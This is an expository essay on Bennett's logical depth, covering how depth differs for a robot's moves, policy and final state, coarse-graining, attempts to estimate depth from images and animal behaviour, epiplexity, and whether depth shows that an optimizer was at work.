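The answer is a single bit and therefore shallow. A complete record of the crossings might be deep, because it would contain the steps of a long calculation that a short program started. But a typical starting position does not encode such a program. When the head moves a hundred cells in one direction, an error of 10^−30 of the box's width grows to the size of the box, so a real particle would stop following the calculation almost at once.

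### Why counting quantum gates is not enough

Circuit complexity looks like a natural version of depth for quantum systems. It is the smallest number of gates needed to produce a given state from a standard starting state. A gate is an elementary operation on one or two qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. If circuit complexity kept growing as a chaotic quantum system ran, we might conclude that the system was getting deeper.

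Bennett objects that circuit complexity measures work by counting gates but does not separately limit how much information their types and positions contain. Among 1,000 qubits there are about 500,000 pairs on which a gate can act, so choosing one takes 19 bits. A circuit with a million freely placed gates can therefore contain 19 million bits of arbitrary choices, and the state it produces may be complicated only in the way that a random string is.

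A commenter on *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* raised a related puzzle. Bennett had said that most quantum states would be shallow, like most bit strings, yet most states of n qubits take exponentially many gates to create. The commenter mentioned one possible solution, a definition by Markus Müller in which the description of a quantum state may itself be a quantum state. A print program can then contain the target state and output it without building it from gates.

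Bennett suggests two restrictions to separate description from work. The circuit must start from an ordinary string of 0s and 1s, and a simple fixed rule must determine its layout from the number of qubits alone. All the arbitrary choices are then in the input, where we can count them, and the number of gates measures only work. A chaotic system that follows one simple law from a simple start might still become deep by this standard, for the same reason as the thousand cells.

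### Boltzmann brains

A deep object might have no optimizer or long computation in its history, because a random fluctuation could assemble it in an instant, along with false signs of a longer past. The extreme case is a Boltzmann brain, which *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes as matter that briefly forms an exact human brain by chance, with false memories.

The slow growth law implies that a fast random process has less than about a 1 in 10^301 chance of producing anything deep with 1,000 bits of confidence, so no one will see it happen in a laboratory. But in a universe that keeps fluctuating forever, even events this rare happen repeatedly, and brains with false memories could vastly outnumber those with real ones.

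Bennett illustrates the problem with a box a million light years across, centered on the sun and with perfectly reflecting walls. Nobody inside would notice the box for half a million years. Over an immense time, its contents would reach equilibrium and then fluctuate. Copies of the present solar system, with all its fossils and laboratory records, would appear by chance far more often than the whole box returned to its original state. Nearly all records that looked like ours would therefore be false. Bennett concludes that to trust their records, the inhabitants of any universe that will reach equilibrium must assume, without support from any observation, that they live unusually early in its history.

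In 2014, Boddy, Carroll and Pollack argued that the universe's late thermal state produces no Boltzmann brains, because nothing there makes a permanent record of them. Bennett and Jess Riedel reply that all human experience may be impermanent too.

Others accept that the fluctuations may occur but reject the conclusion that we are probably among them. *Realism about the external world* reports Carroll's objection that the belief undermines itself, because someone who concludes that her memories are false loses her reasons for believing the physics that led her there. *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (2024) likewise objects that anyone who uses the argument rejects our records of the past but keeps the laws of physics we learned from them.

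*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) draws on work by Marcus Hutter and Müller to argue that whether observers should think they are Boltzmann brains depends on their prior. Observers who give more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs will regard themselves as ordinary, even if they know that their universe is full of Boltzmann brains. One likely reason is that a program has to specify when and where a fluctuation occurs in an immense stretch of time, which may take as many bits as describing the brain directly. Locating an observer who lives soon after a simple start takes far fewer bits.

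Bennett's measure of depth already weights programs by their length, so anyone who accepts it has a reason to prefer the long history to the fluctuation as an explanation of the fossils. Someone who counts every observer equally could conclude the opposite from the same evidence.

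## Actions, policies, outcomes and by-products: which of them is deep

Whether an optimizer looks deep depends on what an observer writes down, as it does for a gas or an automaton. A robot's moves, its policy and the state in which it leaves its surroundings are recorded as three different strings, which can differ greatly in depth.

### Moves, policy and final state

Suppose a robot has to collect 500 coins from a maze of 100 by 100 squares and reach the exit in as few moves as possible. The maze has many loops, so many routes are possible. If several routes tie for shortest, the robot takes the one that comes first alphabetically. The walls and coins are in random positions, so describing the maze takes about 20,000 bits. The best route has 4,000 moves, or 8,000 bits at two bits per move.

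The moves on their own are probably shallow, like the university timetable, because describing the maze takes more than twice as many bits as listing the moves.

If the observer supplies the maze as input, a program that searches for the moves might need only 500 bits of instructions. A fast program could store the order in which to visit the coins, which takes log₂ 500! ≈ 3,800 bits, and work out the shortest path from each coin to the next. The moves may therefore be deep relative to the maze, with up to about 3,300 bits of significance. The real figure is probably lower, because the next coin is usually one of the nearest few. Two or three bits per coin might be enough, which would make the fast program only 500 to 1,000 bits longer than the slow one. No known method solves every such maze quickly, but good route-finding programs solve many of them far faster than trying every order would.

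Relative depth also excludes depth that was already in the maze. Suppose the builder laid out the walls according to a deep string, and a much simpler robot follows the wall on its left. Its moves trace the walls, so a record of them could be nearly as deep as the maze. But anyone who has the maze can compute those moves quickly, so they are shallow relative to the maze.

The first robot's policy covers every maze the robot could face. A minimal program for the policy is shallow, as all minimal programs are. The policy can also be written as a table that lists the best route through each maze. A 4 by 4 maze with a fixed start and exit has 24 places for an inner wall and 16 for a coin, so there are 2^40 possible mazes, or about a trillion. A program can solve one by working outward from the start through every combination of the robot's position and the remaining coins. There are at most 16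 × 2^16 combinations, or about a million.

Larger mazes can be much harder to solve, but the table grows at least as fast as the difficulty. Solving a maze with m squares means examining at most m × 2^m combinations, and the table has at least 2^m entries because every arrangement of coins counts as a separate maze. The total work is therefore never much more than the square of the table's length. If we ignore polynomial differences, the complete table is shallow, even if some of its routes take exponentially long to find from their mazes.

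Anyone who has the table can look up a route at once, so each route is shallow relative to the table. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself*, Bennett calls an object "wise" if it is deep and a large, interesting family of other deep objects is shallow relative to it. The table of routes is wise only if we measure depth on a time scale fine enough for the table to count as deep.

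The final state is the simplest of the three strings, with the coins gone and the robot at the exit. Given the maze, a program can produce this state in one pass by deleting the coins and moving the robot. A robot that wandered at random until it had collected every coin and reached the exit would leave the same state.

Many optimizers aim at shallow states. Daniel C, in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, describes a typical optimizer as one that steers a system from many starting arrangements into a few target ones, as when a builder turns scattered materials into the house on the plans. If a short program can quickly generate the target, the final state is shallow, however hard it was to reach.

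Daniel C adds that the laws of physics are reversible, so an optimizer can't destroy the information about where things started. It can move that information into its surroundings as waste heat, or into its own memory. A log of the robot's moves might therefore be deep relative to the maze even though the emptied maze is not. Waste heat is a much poorer record because any pattern in it disappears once the heat mixes with its surroundings.

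If the surroundings respond quickly and simply to the robot's moves, the slow growth law makes it unlikely that the final state is much deeper than the starting state and the moves together. If the surroundings respond slowly, the outcome can be deeper than the action. For example, typing and running a short program that computes a trillion hashes is a shallow action, but the record the computer eventually prints may be deep.

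### Depth produced earlier and elsewhere

A photocopier can produce a deep page in a few seconds. By the slow growth law, when a fast device produces a deep output, the depth was almost certainly already in its input, its construction, or the two combined. The copy is shallow relative to the original, and the depth here was in the input, since the same photocopier produces a blank copy from a blank sheet.

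A bacterium can divide in as little as twenty minutes. The two new cells get their depth from the parent cell's construction, because the nutrients are shallow. Bennett says that even a single DNA molecule contains evidence of a long history. A small object can hold little significance, but its size doesn't limit how many steps of history it can be evidence for.

A genome's depth differs from the amount of information in it. Bennett says a sizable fraction of a genome's coding capacity records "frozen accidents", evolutionary choices that could just as well have gone another way. These accidents lengthen the genome's description but add little computation. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself*, he imagines an earth where pseudorandom choices from a simple program replaced every accident. Its organisms would have very short descriptions but about the same depth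 as real organisms.

Reflexes are a similar case in behavior. When a puff of air hits someone's eye, the lids close within about a tenth of a second. A record with one bit per puff is shallow. A detailed record of the nerve and muscle activity might be deep. If it is, most of that depth must already have been in the wiring of the nervous system, which natural selection shaped over many generations, because a tenth of a second leaves little time for computing. The process that produced the reflex was an optimizer, but the person who blinks isn't searching for anything.

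Koppel's *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication* describes depth as a measure of how "evolved" a string is, and sophistication as a measure of the planning that went into it. Sophistication is the size of the part of the minimal description that captures the string's general pattern, leaving out its accidental details. Koppel proves that for infinite strings the two measures are equivalent up to a constant, under a suitable translation between them. This makes it hard to separate planned objects from evolved ones by comparing the two.

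### The pull-tab and the fossil

In his talk, Bennett described a beer-can pull-tab he had found on the ground outside the hotel. He called it a trivial and worthless by-product of biological evolution, but he thought it so implausible without evolution that it probably made the ground it lay on nearly as deep as the civilization that produced the beer. He thought deep objects typically "contaminate" their surroundings in this way.

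The fossil is an even clearer case, because nobody designed it. Mud that hardens around a shell preserves the shape of an organism that natural selection produced, but nothing selects one imprint over another. An observer who could measure the depth of every patch of ground would find high values around the tab and the fossil, although neither patch contains an optimizer. The depth is at most evidence that an optimizer existed in the past.

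Not every by-product of an optimizer is deep. Sweat and exhaust heat retain almost nothing of what the runner or the engine did.

No one has calculated the tab's depth, so any estimate of it is a judgment. A program that replayed the earth's history would also have to locate the tab, and specifying one square centimeter of the earth's surface and one second in 4.5 billion years takes about 120 bits. The program would also need the historical accidents that affected the tab's shape, or some simple source of substitutes for them. If a rough outline of a ring and a tongue takes only a few hundred bits to print directly, that outline has little or no depth. A record of the alloy, the coating and the marks of the cutting tools could have much more depth.

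The physicist Joel Lebowitz asked how the tab's complexity compares with that of the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada, and how a Rembrandt compares with a child's crayon drawing. Bennett answered that the Alhambra is deeper, "but maybe not much". Both objects contain evidence of biological and cultural evolution in general. The Alhambra may also contain evidence of processes that beer cans don't require and that a civilization with beer cans would be unlikely to produce as a side effect.

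The same reasoning would make the child's drawing nearly as deep as the Rembrandt. If Bennett is right, human artifacts share most of their depth, and the skill of a particular maker adds comparatively little. Someone who wants to know how much thought went into a palace would have to measure its depth relative to the rest of the civilization.

Seth Lloyd, another physicist, asked whether the tab is as complex as the civilization that produced it. Bennett said the answer depends on how much of the world's history was plausibly necessary to produce the can. It also depends on the reference computer. A serial computer performs one operation at a time, so simulating a thousand workshops for a year takes a thousand times as long as simulating one. A sufficiently parallel computer can simulate them all at once. On the parallel computer, the civilization is deeper than the tab only if it contains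 things that are not plausible by-products of a society that makes beer cans. The gap may be larger on the serial computer.

### Age and depth

An object's age doesn't determine its depth. A fresh photocopy can be deep, and Bennett's rock is shallow even after a billion years, because a short calculation from the half-life and the age gives the expected proportions of its isotopes without simulating the decay of each atom. A rock that contains a fossil may be much deeper than the plain rock beside it, though no older.

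Thermodynamic depth, another proposed measure of complexity, depends on an object's actual history and not just on its present state. When Zurek asked Bennett about it, Bennett replied that, as he understood it, the history of an igneous rock has a large thermodynamic depth because a great deal of energy dissipated along the way. The rock's logical depth is still small. An observer who has only the rock can estimate its logical depth, but would need to know its history to work out its thermodynamic depth.

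### How coarsely to record a system

A coarse record can be predictable even when the exact one is not. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried to coarse-grain all 256 elementary cellular automata by grouping neighboring cells into blocks and giving each block a single new value. A grouping succeeds if the blocks follow a rule of their own, so that running the automaton and then grouping the cells gives the same row as grouping them first and then running the block rule.

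Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Suppose we divide the row into blocks of three cells and write 1 for a block if all three cells are 1, and 0 otherwise. The blocks then follow Rule 128, with one step of Rule 128 for every three steps of Rule 146. Under Rule 128, a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbors were 1 at the previous step, so every run of 1s shrinks from both ends until it vanishes. If coin tosses determine the first row, a block is 1 after fifteen steps of Rule 146 only if 33 particular cells were all 1 at the start, and the chance of that is less than one in eight billion. The coarse record is therefore shallow, because it is almost all zeros, while the exact row still looks complicated.

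Israeli and Goldenfeld found a grouping that works for 240 of the 256 rules, though some of the groupings are trivial. For example, Rule 110, which is universal, never produces the pattern 01010, so a record of which five-cell blocks contain it is blank after the first step. They found no grouping for the other 16 rules, including Rule 30, and don't know whether a larger search would have succeeded.

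Coarse-graining can hide depth, but a short, fast coarse-graining is very unlikely to create it, because it is a quick computation on the exact record and the slow growth law applies. So if the coarse record is deep, the exact record almost certainly was too. We can't infer this when the coarse-graining is long or slow, because an observer could choose a grouping that has a deep string built into it, or one that takes a trillion steps to apply, and the depth would come from the observer.

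Physicists have a similar problem with entropy, because the entropy they calculate for a gas depends on how they divide its possible states into cells. They can even let the cells deform along with the gas, so that the gas never appears to spread out. Zurek proposes to include the description of this grid of cells in the length of the program that describes the gas. A grid of hexagons adds only a few bits, while an elaborate grid adds more bits than it saves. To measure depth, we also have to count the time needed to apply the grid.

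In the discussion after Bennett's talk, Zurek said that observers who can communicate easily will agree on which coarse-grainings are simple. If one engineer can explain her recording scheme to another in a thousand bits, the lengths of the scheme's shortest descriptions in their two languages differ by at most about a thousand bits. That is a small difference for a record of ten million bits, but it could be decisive for a record of five thousand.

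Observers who agree on what is simple may still choose to record different things. Israeli and Goldenfeld give the example of an automaton in which each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow Rule 110 and the digits follow Rule 128. Recording only the letters is as simple as recording only the digits, but the digits are easy to predict, while the letters can carry out any computation. They conclude that whether a detail is redundant depends on which aspects of the system one wants to describe. Similarly, a record of a robot's battery light might be shallow while a record of its arm is deep, so anyone making a claim about the depth of the robot's behavior has to say which record they mean.

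### How much the choice of computer matters

Zurek acknowledges that his proposal leaves some subjectivity, because the observer still has to choose a universal computer. He argues that this subjectivity is easier to control, because computers with short descriptions all give similar program lengths. According to Daniel C, others have argued that switching between any two realistic computers has little effect on algorithmic entropy. These arguments are about program length, so for depth they limit only how much the significance can change.

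Depth depends on the choice of computer more than algorithmic complexity does, as Bennett acknowledged when the information theorist Thomas Cover asked him about it. For example, an ordinary computer can write a random string of a million bits twice in a row in a few million steps. A Turing machine with a single tape needs roughly a trillion, because it has to carry the string across piece by piece. Simulating the first million rows of Rule 30 takes about the same number of cell updates. A depth of a trillion steps could therefore indicate a long history on one computer and simple copying on another. It helps to compare a string's depth with that of other strings produced on the same computer.

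Parallel computing may also make the result of a brute-force search much shallower than the record of a goal-free process that took the same total number of operations. To find the robot's best route by brute force, a million processors can divide the possible orders of the coins among themselves and finish almost a million times sooner than one processor. As far as anyone knows, they can't do the same for a chain of hashes, because each hash needs the result of the one before.

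## Estimating the depth of observed behavior

Even after an observer has chosen a record and a reference computer, no algorithm can determine the depth of every record. A long enough calculation can prove that a record is deep, but there is no general method for proving that one is shallow.

### Proving that a record is deep

Under the probabilistic definition, proving that a record x is deep requires only a lower bound on its total probability P(x) and the probability that a random program prints it within t steps. Suppose x is 10,000 bits long, and a known 2,000-bit program prints it after a very long run. Random coin flips produce that program with probability 2^−2,000, so P(x) is at least that large. The observer then runs every possible program for t steps and adds up the probabilities of those that print x and halt. If they sum to 2^−9,000, fast programs contribute at most a fraction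 2^−7,000 of P(x), and x is t-deep with about 7,000 bits of confidence.

The definition based on compressible programs leads to a similar check. For every program that prints x within the time limit, the observer has to find a description of it that is at least s bits shorter. If such descriptions exist, she will eventually find them by running all the shorter programs side by side.

The list of programs to test is finite, because a program can't read more than t of its own bits in t steps, but it may contain about 2^t programs. Printing 10,000 bits takes at least 10,000 steps, so even the lowest useful time limit allows up to 2^10,000 programs. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* therefore describes the effort of proving a string deep as exponential. For the provably deep 10,000-bit string, a mathematical argument can replace testing every program, but only because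 the string's definition guarantees that fast programs rarely print it, a guarantee that a robot's record lacks.

### Why shallowness is harder to prove

To prove that a record is shallow, one must find a fast program for it and then prove that the program has no description much shorter than itself. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem of Chaitin's that limits such proofs. For any consistent system of axioms and rules of proof, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above L bits, even though nearly all long strings do. On typical machines, L is often no more than a few thousand.

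If there were a proof that some string has a complexity above a large L, a short program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first such proof, and print its string. The program would need only a fixed number of instructions and the number L, so it would describe the string in far fewer than L bits, which contradicts the proof.

A million coin tosses therefore can't be proved shallow at 100 bits of significance. The obvious fast program contains the tosses verbatim, and nobody can prove that a description 100 bits shorter doesn't exist. Bennett notes that such a string might be the output of a small, very slow program that will eventually halt, though we can't predict that it will. He considers this normal in science, where some phenomena always seem more random and less deep than they are because nobody has fully understood them yet.

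An observer can rule out depth in a very regular record by setting a high enough significance level. Suppose a 200-bit program quickly prints a million zeros. The program can't be compressed by more than 200 bits, so the zeros can't be deep at any significance level above 200 bits. The observer can use the same argument to rule out depth in a thermostat's repetitive record, but not in a record that looks like noise.

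A record's depth is easier to estimate if we know what process produced it. No one can prove that a particular long string is random, but it is easy to prove that coin tossing usually produces random strings. Similarly, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* argues that certain random processes can be proved to produce depth, given a standard assumption from cryptography. But someone using depth to test whether an optimizer was at work usually doesn't know the process, so these theorems are of little use to them.

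### Depth from a small memory

General theorems about how much depth a machine can produce also depend on open problems. If P equals PSPACE, a record of moderate length from a controller with a small memory has depth at most polynomial in the size of the memory, which is the same limit as for the rings of Rule 30 cells. A proof that some controller exceeds this limit would therefore prove that P differs from PSPACE, which nobody has done.

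A strong pseudorandom generator is one whose next output bit no efficient method can predict noticeably better than guessing. If such generators exist, then according to *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself*, a machine could produce deep objects with a memory that grows only like a power of the logarithm of their depth. For a depth of a trillion steps, the base-2 logarithm is about 40, so if the power were two, the machine would need on the order of 40² = 1,600 bits of memory.

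### Why failing to find depth proves little

Deep output may look random to anyone with limited time. Consider three records of 256,000 bits each:

- A fair coin produced one of them, so it is almost certainly shallow.
- A cipher expanded a 256-bit secret key into another, which is shallow because the cipher and key form a short, fast program.
- A computer hashed a number a trillion times and kept every billionth output. If no shortcut exists, this record is deep, because producing it from its short description takes about a trillion hashes.

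As far as anyone knows, all three would pass every quick statistical test, and no ordinary compressor would shorten any of them. Someone who guessed the rule behind the hash chain could check that guess, but computing even the first output would take a billion hashes.

Failing to find depth is therefore weak evidence against it. Suppose a method detects 2% of deep records and has no false positives. If the observer initially gives depth a 50% probability and the method finds nothing, that probability falls only to 49.5%.

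A positive finding is usually only partial evidence of depth. Someone who discovers the hashing rule has proved that a description of perhaps a few thousand bits generates all 256,000. The record is therefore highly redundant, and one way of producing it is slow. To conclude that the record is deep, she still has to assume that no program of similar length produces it quickly.

### Timing a decompressor

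In *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity*, Zenil, Delahaye and Gaucherel (2010) made what they believe was the first attempt to apply logical depth to a real-world problem. They used a compressed image file in place of the minimal program, and estimated the image's depth by the time a computer took to decompress the file.

They collected 56 black-and-white images, each 600 by 600 pixels, and saved them as PNG files, a format that loses no information. They then used two other programs to shrink the files by another 10 to 20%. They timed the decompression of each image at least 30 times, in a different random order each time, after warming up the processor and clearing the memory cache.

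The times fell into eight clearly separated groups. Microprocessors, faces, cities, engines and fractals were at the top. Random-looking images came second to last, and uniformly colored ones came last. This order is roughly right, because random and uniform images should both be shallow. A ranking by file size put the random-looking images near the top.

However, the slowest image took only 2.46 times as long to decompress as the fastest, even though the largest file was about 160 times the size of the smallest. The times vary so little because the decompressor goes through the file once, and each instruction either writes new data or copies data it wrote earlier. Its running time is roughly proportional to the amount of data it reads and writes, and all 56 images have the same number of pixels, so the decompression time of an image that took a billion steps per pixel to compute could not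 have stood out.

The times thus depend mainly on which instructions the compressor used. In one test, Zenil and colleagues added more and more random black lines to a white image until it was almost entirely black. The decompression time rose quickly, stayed high for a while and then fell, with sudden jumps along the way. They suspect that the compressor caused the jumps by favoring regularities that are faster to decode.

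PNG can't discover Rule 30's eight-entry table, and images of the pattern received low scores. The low score happens to be correct for a plain Rule 30 image, because the image shows the whole history and takes only about one cell update per pixel to compute. But the hash-chain record, drawn as black and white pixels, would probably get a low score too, although it may be very deep. Scores can also be too high. Fractals came near the top, yet Bennett points out that simple cellular automata can produce self-similar patterns quickly.

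Decompression time is closer to an upper bound on an image's depth, though Zenil and colleagues describe it as a lower bound. The compressed file and the decompressor together form a program that prints the image in that time, so the image can't be deeper than that at any significance level that lets the program qualify. Nobody knows the lowest such level, because nobody knows how much longer the program is than the shortest one that prints the image. Below that level, the depth could be far greater.

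They acknowledge that a few extra bits in the file might shorten the decompression times, and suggest averaging over several compressors. Averaging would make the ranking less dependent on PNG, but ordinary compressors are built to decompress quickly, so all of them would miss slow programs. They also chose the images by hand to cover a range of apparent complexity, and judged the result partly by whether it matched their intuition. The ranking may be a useful measure of visual intricacy, but it provides little evidence about how long anything took to compute.

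### Ants, flies and rats

Records of animal behavior are often much shorter than an image file. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* (Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér, 2023) reanalyzes three earlier experiments with a method designed for short strings. The method runs a sample of about 2.8 trillion small Turing machines, each with five states and two symbols, on blank tapes. The more of these machines print a given string, the lower its estimated complexity. The estimate of depth comes from the smallest, fastest machine that prints the string. Longer records have to be cut into short blocks, whose estimates are combined.

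In the ant experiment, Reznikova and Ryabko used a maze with two to six forks and syrup at one of the ends. A scout of the species *Formica sanguinea* found the syrup, returned, and was in contact with a team of foragers before they set out. The scout's route was recorded as a sequence of turns, with 0 for right and 1 for left. Average contact time for each of 15 routes ranged from 69 to 220 seconds. Zenil and colleagues report that contact time had a correlation of 0.75 with the route's estimated depth and 0.82 with its estimated complexity. They conclude that ants take longer to communicate more complex instructions.

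The depth estimates depend only on the number of turns. Routes with two, three, four or five turns have estimated depths of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and every route with six turns has a depth of 7. The scouts needed 88 seconds for the route 000000 and 220 seconds for 001000, yet both have the same depth. Recalculating the correlation from the published values gives about 0.64 instead of 0.75, and using the number of turns in place of depth also gives about 0.64. The complexity estimates do differ between 000000 and 001000 (5 bits and 7 bits), so the experiment may still be evidence that ants find regular routes easier to communicate. But it isn't evidence about depth, because a program that lists six turns is about as short as a program can be.

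The fruit-fly records are long enough for depth to be meaningful. Maye and colleagues tethered flies in a flight simulator and measured their attempts to turn left or right for up to 30 minutes, which gave about 38,000 data points per fly. One group saw a blank white panorama that did not respond to their turns. The others could steer relative to either a single black stripe or an evenly dashed pattern. Zenil and colleagues analyzed each of 37 flies' turns as a binary string. The flies with the blank panorama had the highest median estimated depth and were the furthest from random. The depth estimates are on a scale from 0 to 1 and don't correspond to a number of steps. Zenil and colleagues conclude that flies without a stimulus do not turn at random, and that an algorithmic process may produce their turns.

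A string of zeros is nonrandom but shallow, so nonrandomness alone doesn't show depth. The block method also can't detect a long computation that connects distant parts of a record. Zenil and colleagues tested their method on strings of up to 12 bits. If the blocks are about that long, the estimate can show that some short patterns are unusually common. But the digits of pi and a series of coin tosses contain short patterns in about the same proportions, so they would receive about the same estimate.

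In the third experiment, by Tervo and colleagues, rats chose between a left and a right hole while a computer predicted each choice, and a rat got a reward only if the prediction was wrong. Twelve rats faced each of three predictors. The weakest responded to strong biases in a rat's recent choices, the next responded to any bias, and the strongest used machine learning to combine many weak trends. The records are strings of left and right choices, at least several hundred bits long, since rats needed 100 to 300 trials just to get ahead of the weakest predictor.

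Estimated depth was higher against the middle predictor than against the weakest or the strongest, while estimated complexity was highest against the strongest. Zenil and colleagues conclude that rats switch to random behavior when they can't outwit their opponent, which agrees with what Tervo and colleagues inferred from brain activity. They also suggest that such a rat has to keep track of its recent moves to imitate randomness, and that this extra computation should increase depth, but the estimate fell. The estimate can't distinguish a rat that chooses at random from one that computes a random-looking sequence.

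Rats could beat the weakest predictor with a simple pattern, such as left-left-right followed by right-right-left, which kept the two choices equally common and earned nearly the maximum reward. The behavior was successful but shallow, so no one could have told from an estimate of its depth how well it worked.

To validate the method, Zenil and colleagues compared estimated complexity with estimated depth for all strings of up to 12 bits. Estimated depth was lower for the simplest and the most random strings than for those in between, as the theory predicts. When they estimated complexity with ordinary compressors, this pattern disappeared. The comparison is a reason to distrust compressors, including the one used in the image study, but it only weakly supports the newer method, because both estimates came from the same sample of machines and strings this short have no robust depth to check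 the estimates against.

### Structure that a limited observer can see

An alternative is to ask how much structure an observer can find within a fixed computing budget. Finzi and colleagues call this amount epiplexity. Their observer looks for a program P that assigns a probability to each possible set of data and needs no more than T steps to do so. The best program minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

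where X stands for the data, |P| is the length of the program in bits, and E is the average over everything the source might produce. The second term is the average number of bits needed to specify the actual data once the program is available. Epiplexity is the length of the best program. The second term, calculated for that program, is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that looks random to this observer.

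For a million coin tosses, the best model is a very short program that treats all outcomes as equally likely. Epiplexity is therefore close to zero, and the time-bounded entropy is about a million bits. For a million zeros, both quantities are close to zero.

Unlike logical depth, epiplexity can be estimated from large datasets. Finzi and colleagues train a neural network to predict the data and plot its error as it learns. The area between this curve and the final error level roughly estimates how much structure the network has learned. They also describe a more rigorous method in which one network learns from data that another generates. For each computing budget, they look for the network size and amount of training data that give the shortest total description.

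Their example of AlphaZero shows why this might help with optimizers. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, without any human games. Its rules and training procedure are easy to describe, so its large trained network has very low Kolmogorov complexity. But an observer who can't repeat the training could predict its play only by storing much of what the network learned. Epiplexity could measure this structure, which a long computation created from a simple start.

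But epiplexity can be low when depth is high. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a strong pseudorandom generator has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity for a polynomial-time observer. They intend this, because such an observer can't learn anything from the output. A deep record that looks random within the observer's budget, as the hash chain might, would get the same values as coin tosses.

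Epiplexity can also be high when depth is low. Suppose a machine answers 10,000 questions with fixed 100-bit answers chosen by tossing coins. Predicting a long record of its answers requires storing all million bits, so the epiplexity is about a million bits. But the record is shallow, because a program that contains the table of answers can print the record quickly.

Lower bounds are hard to prove here too. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. For a million bits, that is about 20 bits of structure, up to a constant factor, and they note that some natural data appears to contain far more. Okamoto's *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2019) proposes a measure that is computable in principle, the size of the smallest circuit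 that can simulate a source of data. But it assumes that the source's probabilities are known, which they rarely are for observed behavior.

Comparing several computing budgets comes closer to measuring depth. A larger budget never lengthens the best total description, since every program that qualified before still qualifies. For a single string x, this total is roughly the length of the shortest program that finishes within T steps. Bennett's second attempt at a definition defines depth as the smallest T at which this length is within s bits of K(x). The total for a deep record would therefore stay high over a long range of budgets and drop sharply once the budget was large enough.

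An observer could look for such a drop by training predictors of different sizes on a robot's behavior. If only the largest could predict it, that would be some evidence of depth, but not proof, because there might be a short, fast program that training failed to find. If none could predict it, the drop might still appear with a larger predictor than any she trained.

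## The inference from a long computation to an optimizer

Suppose an observer has overcome these difficulties and knows that a robot's recorded behavior is deep. To conclude that an optimizer produced it, she needs an argument along these lines:

1. The behavior is deep at a high significance level.
2. So it is implausible that a fast process produced it.
3. So a long computation produced it.
4. Most long computations that yield such behavior are optimizations.
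5. So an optimizer probably produced it.

Bennett's theory supports the inference from logical depth to a long computation. The conclusion that an optimizer produced the behavior also depends on the claim that most such computations are optimizations, which needs separate support.

### From depth to a long computation

If the record is deep with 1,000 bits of confidence, fast programs account for less than one part in 10^301 of its algorithmic probability. The real chance of a fast origin is never that small, because the figure assumes that random programs are a fair model of how things come about. The observer might think there is one chance in a million that the model is badly wrong for this robot and that some quick process she hasn't thought of produced the record. The chance of a fast origin then stays at one in a million or more, however many bits of confidence she has, but that is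 still low enough to dismiss. Beyond about 20 bits, extra bits mainly protect the result against a change of reference computer.

If she has ruled out a fast origin and is willing to ignore Boltzmann brains and similar accidents, she can infer that a long computation produced the behavior. But she can't infer where the computation took place, since the robot may be replaying a stored table.

Saying that an optimizer produced a behavior is informative only if it means that the long computation responsible for the behavior's depth was itself a search or selection by some criterion. In a looser sense, there is an optimizer in the history of everything the robot does, because engineers built the robot and natural selection produced the engineers. The same is true of a computer that hashes a number a trillion times.

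### What significance leaves open

The programs that print a deep record x fall into three groups. Some are fast, some are slow and arrive at x by selecting among alternatives, and some are slow and select nothing. Let F, S and N be the probabilities that a monkey typing at random produces a program from each group, so that

P(x) = F + S + N

Depth with b bits of confidence means that F/P(x) is below 2^−b. The probability that a slow optimizer produced x is S/P(x). When F is negligible, this is almost exactly

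S / (S + N)

This expression does not contain b. The probability of an optimizer is 99% if S is 99 times as large as N, and 1% if N is 99 times as large as S, though the record can have the same depth and significance in both cases. Raising b from 100 to 1,000 makes F smaller but does not change the ratio of S to N.

Since short programs dominate these sums, the ratio of S to N depends mostly on program length. If the shortest search program for x is 20 bits shorter than the shortest slow program without a search, S is roughly a million times N. For the trillion hashes, N is probably larger, because a search program would have to include a criterion that the plain program doesn't need. Changing the reference computer can shift such a difference by hundreds of bits, which could reverse the odds. It is also generally impossible to prove that either program is the shortest of its kind.

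### Rates and prior odds

The observer could instead ask how often different sources produce deep behavior. Imagine 10,000 records, each from a different source, and suppose that 100 of the sources are optimizers. The prior odds of an optimizer are then 1 to 99. If 30% of the optimizers produce deep behavior, the result depends on how often the other 9,900 sources do:

| | 0.3% of other sources are deep | 10% of other sources are deep |
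|---|---|---|
| Deep records from optimizers | 30 | 30 |
| Deep records from other sources | about 30 | 990 |
| Chance that a deep record came from an optimizer | about 50% | about 3% |

Depth multiplies the odds of an optimizer by 100 in one case and by 3 in the other. For the probability to reach 95%, other sources would have to produce deep behavior only about once in 6,300 cases.

All these figures are invented, and real ones would depend on whether she counts mostly tossed coins or mostly computers running long simulations. If Wolfram is right that behavior as complex as Rule 30's is common among simple programs, we can't infer a purpose from complex output alone, because too many systems without a purpose produce it.

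She can only count records whose depth she has noticed. People usually find a short program for a record by guessing it, and "win this endgame" is easier to guess than a particular hash function and starting number. Suppose she recognizes one in five of the deep records from optimizers but only one in a thousand of the others. This leaves six records from optimizers and about one from another source in the right-hand column, so the probability of an optimizer is about 86%. But the probability rises because she recognizes a goal, which she might also have done with a shallow record.

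### Assembly theory

Chemists have tried to measure rates of this kind for a similar inference. Assembly theory, which the chemist Leroy Cronin and the physicist Sara Walker developed with colleagues, infers selection from the number of steps needed to build a molecule and the number of identical copies of it. *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry* (Marshall, Mathis and colleagues, 2021) proposes the theory as a way to detect life without assuming that it resembles ours.

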